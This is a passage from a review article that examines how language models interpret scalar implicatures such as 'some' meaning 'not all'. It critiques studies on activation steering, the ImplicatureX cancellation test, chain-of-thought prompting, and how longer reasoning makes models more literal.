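| Flan-T5 Large | −1.17 | −1.40 to −2.37 | −2.16 to −2.28 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | −0.28 | −0.54 to −2.06 | 0 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | −0.31 | −1.46 to −1.58 | 0 |
| Qwen2 7B | −0.29 | −1.21 to −2.25 | 0 to −1.91 |

The Qwen2 models that differentiated between scales when judging one candidate at a time mostly did not when choosing between two, so the conditions with the highest scores were among the least human-like. Model size had no consistent effect. Larger Flan-T5 models generally favoured "not excellent" more often when answering the questions, but larger Qwen2 models did not.

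It is less certain that the steeper slopes resemble the human pattern, because Cho does not say whose answers determined the order of the scales. If people's answers did, a model whose preferences were unrelated to theirs should have a positive slope about as often as a negative one, but none of the slopes is positive. Each model's scales may instead have been ordered by its own scores, and a steep slope would then mean only that the model treated some scales differently from others.

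The steepest slopes may not reflect gradual declines either. If the slopes are in percentage points per scale, a steady fall from 100 to 0 over 60 scales gives a slope of about −1.7. The steepest possible slope is −2.5, from a model that always strengthens the first thirty scales and never the rest. Flan-T5 Large's −2.37 would be close to that.

A correlation with people's rates for the same scales would be more informative, but the study doesn't give one. Even that would be imperfect for the new sentences GPT-4o wrote, because Aparicio and Ronai (2025) found in *Scalar implicature rates vary within and across adjectival scales* that people's rates differ between uses of a single adjective scale. The models are also small and old by current standards. Their results are mainly useful as a warning about methods and don't establish how a current model would handle the 60 scales.

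### Pushing models towards the strengthened reading

Researchers can also alter a model's internal representations, a technique called activation steering. Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, applied it to 121 scales in versions of Llama 3, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and OLMo. Each item consisted of three sentences, such as "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" and the same sentence with "all" and with "not all". From a few items per scale, Cho computed a vector *v* that points from the "all" versions towards the "not all" versions, and added a multiple of it to the representation *h* of the original sentence:

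*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

An item counted as strengthened if *h*′ was closer to the "not all" version than to the "all" version. Without steering, few items were strengthened in any of the four models. This contrasts with Cho and Kim's result for BERT and GPT-2, but they compared "not all" with "possibly all", the literal reading of "some", rather than with plain "all".

Using the same α for every scale made strengthening much more common but removed the differences between scales. The correlation between the scales' strengthening rates before and after steering was between −0.02 and 0.05. Cho then sorted the scales into five grades by how readily they lead to the inference, with "some" in the highest grade and "or" in the middle one, and steered the higher grades more strongly. The correlations were then between 0.27 and 0.39. Cho concludes that the models' representations already encode graded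 sensitivity, which steering can recover.

The design makes that conclusion hard to support. Since *v* points towards "not all", a large enough push will bring almost any sentence closer to that reading, whatever the model has learned about implicature. The differences between scales then come from the grades rather than from the model. Weaker pushes for the lower grades would also leave more of the original differences intact, which could produce the higher correlations without any match to the human pattern. Cho could have tested this by assigning the five strengths to the scales at random. If the correlations stayed near 0.3, they would not reflect scalar diversity. Cho also steered representations already extracted from the models, so no model produced an answer whose reading could have changed.

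## The ImplicatureX test of 2026: recognising and withdrawing "not all"

A speaker who says "Some places really nail them for tax" can take back the suggestion of "not all" by adding "I think they all do that now." None of the experiments above checked whether a model that has inferred "not all" drops the inference after the speaker takes it back. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) introduced the ImplicatureX dataset to test this.

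### The items and the human ratings

ImplicatureX has 271 items in four groups:

| Group | Items | What someone says | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" in telephone conversations | 46 | Some places nail them for tax. | Not all places do. |
| Newspaper passages | 31 | New strains of Fuji apple age as well as Granny apples. | Fuji apples last as long as Granny apples. |
| Two-line dialogues from earlier tests | 144 | "Do you need help?" "I think Cai wanted someone to buy drinks." | You can help by buying drinks for Cai. |
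| Natural telephone dialogue | 50 | We're close to the golf course. | They play golf near home. |

The "some" sentences come from the conversations that Degen studied, and the researchers wrote a cancelling sentence for each. In the natural dialogues, one of the speakers says the cancelling sentence. For example, "We're close to the golf course" is followed by "Unfortunately the house is taking up time."

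Two linguists first judged the same batch of 53 items, seven of which had an obviously wrong implicature or cancellation to check that the judges were paying attention. They agreed 85 percent of the time on whether an implicature was plausible and 86 percent on whether the cancellation worked. Both accepted about 87 percent of the implicatures, so they would have agreed 77 percent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is

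(0.85 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) ≈ 0.34,

and for the cancellations it is 0.32. Spinoso-Di Piano's team attributes the low values to the rarity of rejected items, which is reasonable, but it also means that the figures say little about how well the linguists agreed on bad items. One linguist checked the remaining batches alone. The checks led to 18 new implicatures and 27 new cancellations, and the researchers dropped seven items, four of them "some" sentences.

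Ninety native English speakers then rated how likely each implicature was, from 1 ("absolutely impossible") to 7 ("absolutely certain"). Five people rated each item with its cancelling sentence, and five others rated it without. Because people may use the scale differently, the researchers converted each rating to a z-score, which is the rating minus that person's average, divided by the standard deviation of that person's ratings. They counted an implicature as recognised if its mean z-score was above 0. All 46 "some" sentences met this threshold, so the human score is 100 percent.

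The 100 percent is surprising because Degen's raters often found little sign of "not all" in these conversations. The linguists had already removed or rewritten implausible items, which would raise the score, and the scoring is also lenient. Half the items in each session had a cancelling sentence, which lowered everyone's average. Someone who rated every uncancelled implicature 4 and every cancelled one 2 would average 3, so each 4 would count as recognition even though it is the middle of the scale. During practice, people were also asked to try again if they rated an uncancelled implicature below 4 or a cancelled one above 4. The 100 percent therefore means only that people rated "not all" above their session average, and some may not have inferred it.

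### Three measures

The models saw the utterance and an interpretation, such as "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax," and had to say whether the interpretation was true or false. Write *u* for the utterance, *c* for the cancelling sentence and *b* for the interpretation. *P*(*b* | *u*) is the probability of "True" after rescaling so that "True" and "False" sum to 1, averaged over both orders of the options. The three measures are the percentages of items that satisfy these conditions:

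- **Recognition:** *P*(*b* | *u*) > *P*(¬*b* | *u*)
- **Cancellation:** *P*(*b* | *u*) > *P*(*b* | *u*, *c*)
- **Belief update:** both of the above

Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.94 when it is the first option and 0.86 when it is the second. The average, *P*(*b* | *u*), is 0.90 and *P*(¬*b* | *u*) is 0.10, so the model has recognised the implicature. The probability after the cancelling sentence determines whether the model passes the other two measures. The last row adds a model with a lower starting probability.

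| Before | After | Recognition | Cancellation | Belief update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | pass | pass | pass |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | pass | pass | pass |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | pass | fail | fail |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | fail | pass | fail |

The model in the second row still gives "not all" a probability close to 1 after the speaker has said that they all do it, but it gets the same score as the model in the first row. A stricter test would also require this probability to fall below 0.5.

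The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, shows that a cancellation score can mean little. With thinking turned off, it preferred "False" for every item, so its recognition score is 0. It still scored 45.7 percent on cancellation for the "some" sentences and 74.2 percent for the newspaper passages, because its already low probabilities happened to drop slightly further.

The GPT models' probabilities were not available, so the researchers sampled ten answers per item and used the share of "True". A fall in the probability of "True" from 0.90 to 0.89 counts for Qwen3 but is too small to show up in ten answers. If a GPT model answers "False" all ten times before the cancelling sentence is added, it can't pass the cancellation measure.

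### How the models scored

The table gives percentages. The last column is for the natural dialogues, and the others are for the "some" sentences.

| | Recognition | Cancellation | Belief update | Recognition, natural dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 46 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.7 | 76.1 | 71.7 | 60 |
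| Qwen3-32B | 95.7 | 97.8 | 93.5 | 48 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.1 | 87.0 | 82.6 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 with thinking | 82.6 | 93.5 | 80.4 | 44 |

The researchers tested 28 combinations of model and thinking mode, and seven matched the human recognition score on "some". In the paper's introduction, they say that GPT-5.4 with thinking also matched it, but it recognised only 38 of the 46 implicatures. The 95 percent interval around that score runs from about 69 to 91 percent, so its gap from 100 percent is unlikely to be due to chance. A score of 95.7 percent is only two sentences short of 100 percent, and that gap could easily be due to chance.

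Models did worse on conversation. On the two-line dialogues, the best model scored 81 percent, while people scored 91 percent. On the natural dialogues, people scored 78 percent. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues report 60 percent as the best model result, but they compare only the largest models of each family. The smaller Qwen3-4B matched the human score, though it scored only 59 percent on the two-line dialogues.

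Every correct answer in the recognition test is "True", so a model that always answered "True" would get 100 percent. The practice and attention checks for human participants included implicatures they should reject, but the models' recognition score includes no such items. This makes it hard to tell whether a high-scoring model recognises implicatures or just tends to agree.

### Taking away the utterance

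To measure the models' prior assumptions, the researchers removed the utterance and reworded the question to ask about prior knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still scored 100 percent on "some". Fifteen of the 28 combinations scored higher without the utterance, and six scored lower. All four GPT results were higher without it. The gap was largest for GPT-5.2 with thinking, which scored 93.5 percent without the utterance and 67.4 percent with it.

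Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues say models may have memorised "not all" as the reading of "some". World knowledge could also produce the same scores. "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax" is very likely true because tax rates differ from place to place, and a model could know that without associating "some" with "not all". People might also agree with many of these statements from world knowledge alone, but the study collected no ratings from people who hadn't seen the utterance.

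Given the control, a high recognition score is no evidence that the models inferred anything from the utterance, though the control doesn't prove that they ignored it. The recognition measure compares *b* with ¬*b* only after the utterance, so an item counts as recognised even if the model gives "not all" a probability of 0.95 both before and after "some".

The cancellation results don't fill this gap. "I think they all do that now" conflicts with "not all" whatever came before it. A model that considered "not all" likely from the start and understood the word "all" could pass all three measures without strengthening "some". Qwen3-32B's 93.5 percent on belief update is equally consistent with human-like inference and with this alternative.

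Some other multiple-choice tests have the same problem. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports that in 11 of 12 cases, models shown only the answer options, without the question, did significantly better than they would have by always picking the most common answer. It recommends publishing these options-only scores next to the ordinary ones and building items in pairs, as in Winograd schemas, where changing a word or two changes the correct answer.

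The IMPPRES items of Jeretič and colleagues already allow one such comparison, since "Not all skateboards tipped over" follows "some skateboards" in one pair and "all skateboards" in another. A model that always favoured "not all" would fail the second. But a model can pass both by combining a prior towards "not all" with a literal understanding of "all". A better control would add a version with "at least some", which has the same literal meaning as "some" but blocks the implicature. It would also use facts that the model can't know, so that "all" is about as likely as "not all" beforehand. Here are two imaginary models' probabilities for "Not all of the boxes are sealed":

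| Utterance | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the boxes are sealed. | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| At least some of the boxes are sealed. | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All of the boxes are sealed. | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Both models understand "all", but only Model B strengthens "some", and the difference between its first two probabilities measures by how much.

Researchers could also use Degen's ratings of the telephone sentences to test whether adding the utterance raises the probability of "not all" more for the sentences where people inferred it strongly. A general belief that most things are true of only some cases wouldn't produce that pattern once the no-utterance probability had been subtracted.

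### With and without thinking

The researchers ran every Qwen3 model both with and without thinking, and capped the thinking at 512 tokens. These are the percentages for the "some" sentences, without thinking and then with it:

| Qwen3 model | Recognition | Cancellation | Belief update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0 → 97.8 | 45.7 → 82.6 | 0 → 80.4 |
| 1.7B | 84.8 → 43.5 | 60.9 → 87.0 | 56.5 → 41.3 |
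| 4B | 100 → 100 | 30.4 → 82.6 | 30.4 → 82.6 |
| 8B | 100 → 80.4 | 82.6 → 95.7 | 82.6 → 76.1 |
| 14B | 89.1 → 58.7 | 67.4 → 97.8 | 60.9 → 58.7 |
| 32B | 95.7 → 93.5 | 97.8 → 97.8 | 93.5 → 91.3 |

Thinking lowered recognition in four of the six models, though the change was only one sentence in the largest model. Cancellation improved in every model except the largest, which had missed only one sentence without thinking. Thinking also lowered recognition and improved cancellation in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Kou and colleagues later found a similar shift away from "not all" with a different question and much longer thinking.

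Thinking seems to have lowered recognition in Qwen3-14B mainly by changing how the model used the utterance, rather than by weakening its prior. The score fell by 30 points when the utterance was present, but only from 100 to 93.5 percent without it.

One explanation is that thinking changed how the model understood the question. The word "interpretation" suggests the speaker's meaning, while "true or false" suggests logic. Kou's team treats true/false questions as favouring the literal reading for a similar reason. A model that applies logical entailment has reason to answer "False", which the recognition score counts as a failure. Asking what the speaker believes would better test whether the model can still draw the inference.

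### Explicit and implicit cancellation

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the cancelling sentences with explicit denials. The "some" items used sentences like "In fact, all of them showed up." In the conversations, the speaker added a line like "Though I don't mean to imply that I can't help you."

Explicit denials mostly solved the problem for "some". Qwen3-4B's cancellation score rose from 30.4 to 87.0 percent, Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 76.1 to 97.8, and 21 of the 28 combinations scored above 95. The original sentences were often less clear. In one that the linguists judged, the speaker says "I was trying to think about some of my favorite people" and then adds that they started trying to list them all. A reader could take this as a change of plan, in which case "not all" still holds for the first attempt.

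On the natural dialogues, explicit denials raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 60 to 84 percent but left Qwen3-32B at 78. The GPT models reached only 48 to 50 percent. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues suggest that models may have trouble interpreting negation. The scoring could also explain the GPT models' results, because they had recognised only 44 to 50 percent of these implicatures. If all ten of a model's answers were already "False", a denial could not lower the share of "True" answers, even if the model understood it.

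The researchers also tried sentences that support the implicature and so should raise the probability of "not all", such as a remark that some places are exempt from the tax. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probability rose for only 4 of the 46 "some" items and fell or stayed the same for the other 42. Some of those probabilities may have been too close to 1 to rise. But adding almost any sentence may also lower this model's confidence, which would make the 35 falls after the original cancelling sentences weaker evidence that it understood them.

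The researchers tested unrelated follow-up sentences, which could have settled this, but they scored only whether the model's answer stayed the same, not how often the probability fell. Qwen3-32B gives better evidence that a model responds to the content of the second sentence. With thinking turned off, its probability fell after 45 of the 46 cancelling sentences but rose after 22 of the 46 supporting ones.

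## What longer reasoning does to "some" and "or"

In the ImplicatureX test, thinking made most of the Qwen3 models less likely to accept "not all". But the models had at most 512 tokens for thinking and had to judge whether an interpretation was "true", a word that encourages a logical answer. Isolating the effect of thinking requires changing its length while keeping the model and the question the same, as Kou and colleagues did in 2026. Earlier studies changed the prompt instead, and their results conflicted.

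### Chain-of-thought prompts

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, or showing it examples solved that way. In *Is the Pope Catholic?*, Kim, Taylor and Kang (2023) tried it on indirect answers with the OpenAI model text-davinci-003. In one example, Esther asks Juan whether he is going to Paul's party, and he replies that he has to work late. The model has to say whether he means yes or no. The table shows how often the model was right on two collections of such exchanges.

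| Prompt | LUDWIG (600 items) | BIG-bench (492 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 63% | 68% |
| Solved examples | 71% | 77% |
| Solved examples with reasoning | 87% | 91% |

People average 86.2 percent on LUDWIG. The reasoning in the examples follows Grice closely: Juan's reply does not literally answer the question, Esther has no reason to think that he has stopped cooperating, and work usually comes before parties, so he must mean no. Besides giving the model room to reason, the examples showed it that an indirect reply implies an answer and that background knowledge will supply it. Some of the gain could come from that guidance. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) later compared prompts that explain Grice's theory or relevance theory with a plain instruction to think step by step.

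Park, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Competence Evaluation of Large Language Models for the Korean Language*, found that prompting models to reason mostly lowered their scores. They wrote 120 short scenes in Korean, each with four interpretations for the model to choose from. In one scene, Cheol-su is practising the violin and Yeong-hee remarks that her dog plays better. One of the choices is the literal interpretation, that the dog is the better violinist. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt lowered GPT-4's score from 81.1 to 77.2 percent. With four solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 89.2 percent if the examples gave only answers and 84.4 percent if they included reasoning. Including reasoning in the examples lowered the score of the Korean model HyperCLOVA X from 84.1 to 71.9 percent.

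The researchers attribute the losses to a bias towards literal interpretations. Some of the loss may instead have come from models picking several options at once, which they often did after seeing four examples with reasoning. One of the five models, LDCC-Solar, gained three points from the step-by-step instruction but scored zero with longer prompts, where it mostly repeated the prompt or produced stray words.

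The two studies are compatible. "I have to work late" has no literal yes-or-no answer, so reasoning can help a model find the implied one. The violin scene does have a literal answer, and reasoning can lead a model to choose it over the implied one. "Some" also has a literal meaning that a model could choose, although neither study tested "some" or "or".

### Changing only the amount of thinking

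Many reasoning models let the user turn thinking off, limit it or choose an effort level. These settings don't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Kou and colleagues used the settings to test 40 open models and seven closed ones.

The "some" and "or" items come from IMPPRES. In one item, a speaker says "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and the second statement is "Not all teenagers criticize Guy". The model answers yes or no to the question "Would you conclude that the speaker believes the second statement is true?" "Yes" counts as the strengthened reading and "no" as the literal one. Each model answered every item three times, with the options in random order.

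Let *rᵢ* be the share of a model's usable answers to item *i* that take the strengthened reading. The reading rate is the average over all *N* items, and the thinking effect is the change in that rate:

*R* = (1/*N*) Σ *rᵢ*

Δ*R* = *R*(full thinking) − *R*(no thinking)

Suppose a model answers each of three items three times, and gives the strengthened answer three times on the first item, twice on the second and never on the third. Then *R* is (1 + 2/3 + 0)/3, or about 56 percent. If thinking lowers those counts to one, zero and zero, *R* falls to 11 percent and Δ*R* is about −44 percentage points. "Full thinking" means the model reasons until it stops on its own or reaches the limit of 8,192 tokens.

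The table gives Δ*R* in percentage points for some of the models. Some models have no setting that turns reasoning off, so the researchers inserted an empty thinking block as the baseline for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and compared the highest effort setting with the lowest for gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5. The last column gives the change in accuracy on LUDWIG's indirect answers.

| Model | "Some" | "Or" | Indirect answers |
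|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −37.2 | −61.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | −21.8 | −13.1 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +2.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −50.0 | −57.6 | +26.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 | +3.2 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | +2.5 |

Turning thinking on lowered the rate of the strengthened reading of "some" from about 30 percent of answers to about 1 percent in Qwen3-8B, and from about 65 to about 15 percent in Qwen3-32B. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt with thinking off had a smaller effect, lowering Qwen3-32B's rate to 46 percent.

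Thirty of the 40 open models became significantly more literal about "some", "or" or both. Chance can't explain that number, since with two words per model and 95 percent intervals, it would produce only about two such shifts across the 40 models. The models are far from independent, because nearly half are Qwen models or derive from one, but the shift also occurred in models from OpenAI, Microsoft, Xiaomi and LG.

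The main comparison used only 26 to 33 items per word, so the researchers repeated it for some of the models with 300. In this larger set, the figures for both words fell by 37.7 points in Qwen3-8B, and 47 of the 48 changes remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The fall in Qwen3-8B was similar with a machine-translated German version. It was smaller with the Chinese version, but annotators found errors in 3 of the 20 Chinese items they checked.

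Of the other ten open models, four moved towards the strengthened reading, one became more literal only in the yes-or-no format, and five showed no significant change. DeepSeek-V4, which is not in that count, also moved towards the strengthened reading of "some", by 8.9 points for Pro and 16.9 for Flash. Among the closed models, only GPT-5 became significantly more literal about both words. GPT-5.4 became more literal about "or" but not "some", and o4-mini did not change significantly on either.

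Thinking affected other inferences differently. Accuracy on indirect answers mostly held or improved. On Circa, another collection of indirect answers, Qwen3-8B gained 17.5 points, and none of the 14 models tested became significantly worse. Qwen3-8B also gained 10.7 points on figurative language and 22.2 on presuppositions, and its strengthened readings of scales like good/excellent rose by 5.5 points. So thinking did not make the model more literal in general. As in the older prompting studies, the losses came where a literal answer was available, although scales like good/excellent were an exception.

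### A little thinking has the opposite effect

The researchers also stopped Qwen3-8B after a fixed number of thinking tokens. These are the changes in the strengthened reading compared with no thinking:

| Thinking allowed | "Some" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | +37.2 | +4.0 |
| 512 tokens | +5.1 | −15.2 |
| 1,024 tokens | −21.8 | −31.3 |
| Until the model stops | −28.2 | −36.4 |

When its thinking was cut off at 128 tokens, the model strengthened "some" in two thirds of its answers, more than twice as often as without thinking. At the cutoff, the researchers inserted a sentence that Qwen3 uses to wrap up its thinking, which mentions limited time. Leaving this sentence out made little difference at 1,024 tokens: without it, the rate of strengthening "some" fell by 24.4 points.

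When Kou and colleagues ran the ImplicatureX test on Qwen3-8B, recognition of "not all" fell from 100 percent without thinking to 89.9 percent with thinking capped at 512 tokens, and to 65.2 percent with no cap. The original test therefore cut thinking off before most of this drop appeared.

A second method tracks how the model's reading changes during a single piece of reasoning. The researchers let a model finish thinking, cut the trace after its first 32, 64, 128 or more tokens, closed the thinking block and made the model answer from what was left. In Qwen3-8B, the rate of the strengthened reading of "some" was 35.8 percent with an empty trace, rose to 52.0 percent after 128 tokens and fell to 1.1 percent by the end. The rate for "or" also rose at first, by 16.9 percentage points. The researchers call this pattern "entertain, then cancel".

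In other models, the rate falls without rising first. In Qwen3-32B it had dropped 17 points after 128 tokens and 57 points by the end. In Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning it fell from 61.5 to 9.0 percent. In Skywork-OR1 it dropped within the first 32 tokens and then stayed flat, with no sign of an early phase in which the model accepts the inference.

The curves show averages, but the researchers also sorted individual traces. In 67.4 percent of Qwen3-8B's traces for "some", the model gave a strengthened answer at one or more early cuts and a literal answer at the end. This is weak evidence that the model switched interpretations as it reasoned, because each trace had up to eight cuts. If a model gave the strengthened answer at random 13 percent of the time, 67 percent of traces with eight cuts would contain at least one such answer, since 1 − 0.87⁸ ≈ 0.67. The average curve is better evidence,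 because random answers would not make it rise and then fall to almost zero.

Even the curve doesn't show what the model "thought" at each point, because cutting a trace is an intervention, and the answer can differ from what the text just before the cut suggests. In one published example, the model was asked whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. In its trace, the model noted that all elephants are mammals and went back and forth on the answer. The trace was cut just after the model suggested that the answer may be no, but the model then answered yes.

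Cutting the reasoning short may also distort the answers. In two Qwen3.5 models and Phi-4-reasoning, the share of strengthened answers for scales like good/excellent jumped above 40 percent when reasoning was cut after 32 to 64 tokens. However, the probabilities the models gave to the two options at that point changed little and were still higher for the literal one. An early rise in strengthened sampled answers is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a model has drawn an inference.

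The researchers had also predicted that words such as "technically" would come just before the switch to the literal reading. In Qwen3-8B, such words preceded the switch in only 20.6 percent of the traces that had one, and they were at least as common in traces without one. The switch therefore doesn't depend on such words.

### Does the model change its reading or just its answer?

In the main experiment, "yes" is always the strengthened answer, so a model that simply answers "yes" more often after thinking will seem more pragmatic, and one that answers "no" more often will seem more literal. Kou and colleagues checked for this bias in three ways.

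The first check removed the speaker's sentence and kept only the question about the second statement. Without that sentence, a change in "yes" answers can't come from how the model reads "some". Another check changed the question to whether it is "still left open" that the second statement is true, which made "no" the strengthened answer. The last check replaced yes and no with three options: if the speaker's sentence is true, the second statement must be true, may be true or false, or must be false.

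The table gives the change in percentage points from least to most thinking for three closed models. It pools the items with "some", "or" and modals.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened, original question | −15.2 | +19.2 | +10.8 |
| "Yes" without the speaker's sentence | +26.9 | +7.9 | +3.9 |
| Strengthened, reversed question | −3.4 | −13.0 | +5.0 |
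| Strengthened, three-way choice | −8.8 | −9.7 | −1.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to have become more pragmatic on the original question and more literal on the reversed one. It said "yes" more often to both, and also when there was no "some" or "or" to interpret, so much of the rise in its strengthened rate on the original question is a change in how it answers questions. Claude Opus 4.8 moved slightly towards the strengthened reading on both questions, which suggests a small real change. GPT-5 said "yes" far more often without the speaker's sentence. That tendency should have raised its strengthened rate on the original question, but the rate fell, so a bias towards "yes" can't explain its literal shift there. Its fall on the reversed question was too small to be significant.

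DeepSeek-V4 answered only the original question, so its rise could have the same cause as Sonnet's. Two of the four open models that seemed to become more pragmatic, Magistral-Small and an early version of openPangu, also mostly shifted towards "yes".

The same check weakens the evidence from Qwen3-8B, the model with the clearest curve. Without thinking, it gave almost no strengthened answers to the reversed question. Thinking raised that rate by 22.7 points and lowered the rate on the original question by 37.7 points, which means the model answered "no" more often to both. Averaging the two changes gives a fall of about 8 points. This correction is crude, because a rate that starts near zero can only rise, but it suggests that the 37.7-point fall overstates how much the model's reading changed.

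The evidence from Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b is firmer. With the reversed question, Qwen3.5-9B's strengthened rate still fell by 31.7 points, and gpt-oss-20b's fell by 11.7 points for "some". A preference for "yes" or for "no" can't produce a fall in both versions of the question.

In the three-way choice, 21 of 24 open models became more literal about at least one of the words. Qwen3-8B fell by 34.0 points on "some" and 13.8 on "or". The format removes the problem with yes and no but introduces another, because the question is about what must be true if the first sentence is true. For "some" followed by "not all", the correct answer to that question is "may be true or false". A model that chooses this option more often is answering an entailment question better, but it may still interpret the speaker the same way. Kou and colleagues therefore use the format to check for answer bias, not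 as a repeat of the question about belief. A three-way question about what the speaker believes would avoid both problems.

### Labels that people might reject

Some of the answers that count as strengthened are doubtful. The strict IMPPRES label for "all" followed by "some" is harder to defend when the question is about belief. In one item, a speaker says "All teenagers criticize Guy", and the model has to say whether the speaker believes that "Some teenagers criticize Guy" is false. The study counts "yes" as the strengthened answer, but a person who heard the first sentence would hardly conclude that the speaker denies the second. In the published trace for this item, the model reasons that if all of them do it then some do, and answers "no". The study counts this as the literal answer, though it seems better than "yes".

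The pairing of "no teenagers" with "not all teenagers" has the same problem, so two of the six target pairings are doubtful. If all six are equally common, a model that accepted these two without thinking and rejected them after thinking would show a fall of 33 points without changing its reading of "some" in any clear case. Qwen3-8B's fall of 37.7 points is only slightly larger. Under the same assumption, at least 22 points of Qwen3-32B's 55.6-point fall must come from the clearer pairings.

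The doubtful labels can't explain Qwen3-8B's low rate of strengthening at the end of the trace, though. At that point it gave the strengthened answer on 1.1 percent of items across all the pairings. Even if all of those answers were on items where "some" is followed by "not all", which make up a sixth of the total, the model would have drawn the textbook inference on at most 7 percent of them.

Nobody has published human answers to these items. The researchers had planned to compare the models' rates with people's rates for each scale, but did not. In other studies with similar questions, people inferred "not all" from "some" in 62 to 96 percent of their answers, so a rate below 7 percent is probably far from human. On "all" followed by "some is false", though, thinking may well have moved the model closer to people, a difference that a single rate for all six pairings does not show.

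The overall rate also hid opposite effects in Qwen3.8-27B, a newer Qwen model. With thinking, its strengthened rate for the "some" items fell by 59.7 points where both sentences were negative, as in "not all" followed by "none". It rose by 56.2 points where a negative sentence came before a positive one, as when "Not all teenagers criticize Guy" leads to "Some teenagers criticize Guy". The model rejected some inferences more often and accepted another, which is just as much an implicature, more often, so the overall fall of 13.7 points on the larger set of items gives the misleading impression that it became moderately more literal.

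Before the main runs, the researchers predicted that thinking would lower the combined strengthened rate for the IMPPRES implicature items, which include modals and adjectives as well as "some" and "or". This prediction failed. In Qwen3-14B, the combined rate went from 14.5 to 15.0 percent. The narrower claim that thinking lowers the rate for "some" and "or" did hold for Qwen3-14B on the larger set of items, where the rate fell by 22.6 percentage points for "some" and 15.9 for "or".

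### Default or effort?

Kou and colleagues use the results to compare relevance theory's effort account with Levinson's default account. If the inference takes effort, a model that thinks longer should draw it more often. If the inference is a default, longer thinking gives a model more opportunity to withdraw it. They conclude that their results fit the default account better.

In the models that thought until they stopped, the strengthened rate mostly fell, whereas the effort account in its simple form predicts a rise. But if the strengthened reading were a default, it should be most common before any thinking. In Qwen3-8B it became more common over the first 128 tokens, as the effort account predicts. Qwen3-32B and Phi-4-reasoning had no early rise, so they fit the default account better.

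In Levinson's account, hearers also need a reason to withdraw the inference "not all", and nothing in "Some teenagers criticize Guy" suggests that all of them do. The model seems instead to switch from working out what the speaker believes to working out what the words guarantee. That would explain why it does better on indirect answers, where the words alone guarantee nothing useful, and worse on "some". If so, the effect is a change of standard, which neither account describes.

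A test of mental load didn't favour the effort account either. Relevance theory suggests that a distracted hearer should draw fewer implicatures. The researchers put 2,048 words of unrelated text before each item and turned thinking off. The rate of strengthened readings fell from 22.6 to 14.2 percent in Qwen3-8B but rose from 14.5 to 20.9 percent in Qwen3-14B.

In Bott and Noveck's experiment, people gave the strengthened reading of "some" more often when they had longer to answer. Most of these models give it less often when they are allowed to reason until they stop, so the length of a trace is a poor stand-in for the time or effort a person spends. The findings rule out the simplest effort account as a description of these models and moderately support the default account for some of them, but they don't settle how people strengthen "some".

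### Recovering the strengthened reading

If the strengthened reading is more common early in the trace, a developer could take the answer from there. Kou and colleagues tested this on questions about what a speaker who says "some" or "or" believes. They took the answer after the first 128 tokens for those questions and after full thinking for all others. The strengthened reading rose from 1.2 to 20.5 percent on the target items in Qwen3-8B, and from 2.2 to 8.1 percent in a DeepSeek model built on the same base. Describing the task in the prompt raised the rates on these items to only 3.5 and 2.6 percent, though it raised the overall score more.

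The method leaves questions with a literal answer alone, so accuracy on them could not fall. It depends on recognising beforehand which questions are about a speaker's meaning. The researchers did that from the wording of their own templates, which ordinary users don't follow. They don't report results for the same questions with the model's thinking switched off. In the earlier comparison, Qwen3-8B strengthened "some" in 38.8 percent of its answers without thinking, so switching thinking off might work as well as the method or better.

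Another approach keeps the full trace but begins it with a fixed sentence about what the speaker intends to convey. The researchers compared this with two control sentences of the same length, one about careful reasoning and one about what the words strictly entail. The table gives the strengthened rate for "some", in percent.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 29.5 | 65.4 | 39.7 |
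| Full thinking | 0.0 | 15.4 | 1.3 |
| Full thinking, sentence about intent | 12.8 | 29.5 | 44.9 |
| Full thinking, sentence about care | 2.6 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| Full thinking, sentence about entailment | 9.0 | 9.0 | 5.1 |

Qwen3.5-9B recovered completely. In Qwen3-8B, the sentence about intent did little better than the one about entailment, the difference was well within the variation between runs, and accuracy on indirect answers fell from 83.5 to 78.2 percent. Neither Qwen3-8B nor Qwen3-32B regained half of what thinking had removed, which was the researchers' target. Still, the rate with the sentence about intent was about four times the rate with the better control sentence in Qwen3.5-9B, and nearly three times in Qwen3-32B. This supports the idea that the shift toward literal readings depends on how the model interprets its task.

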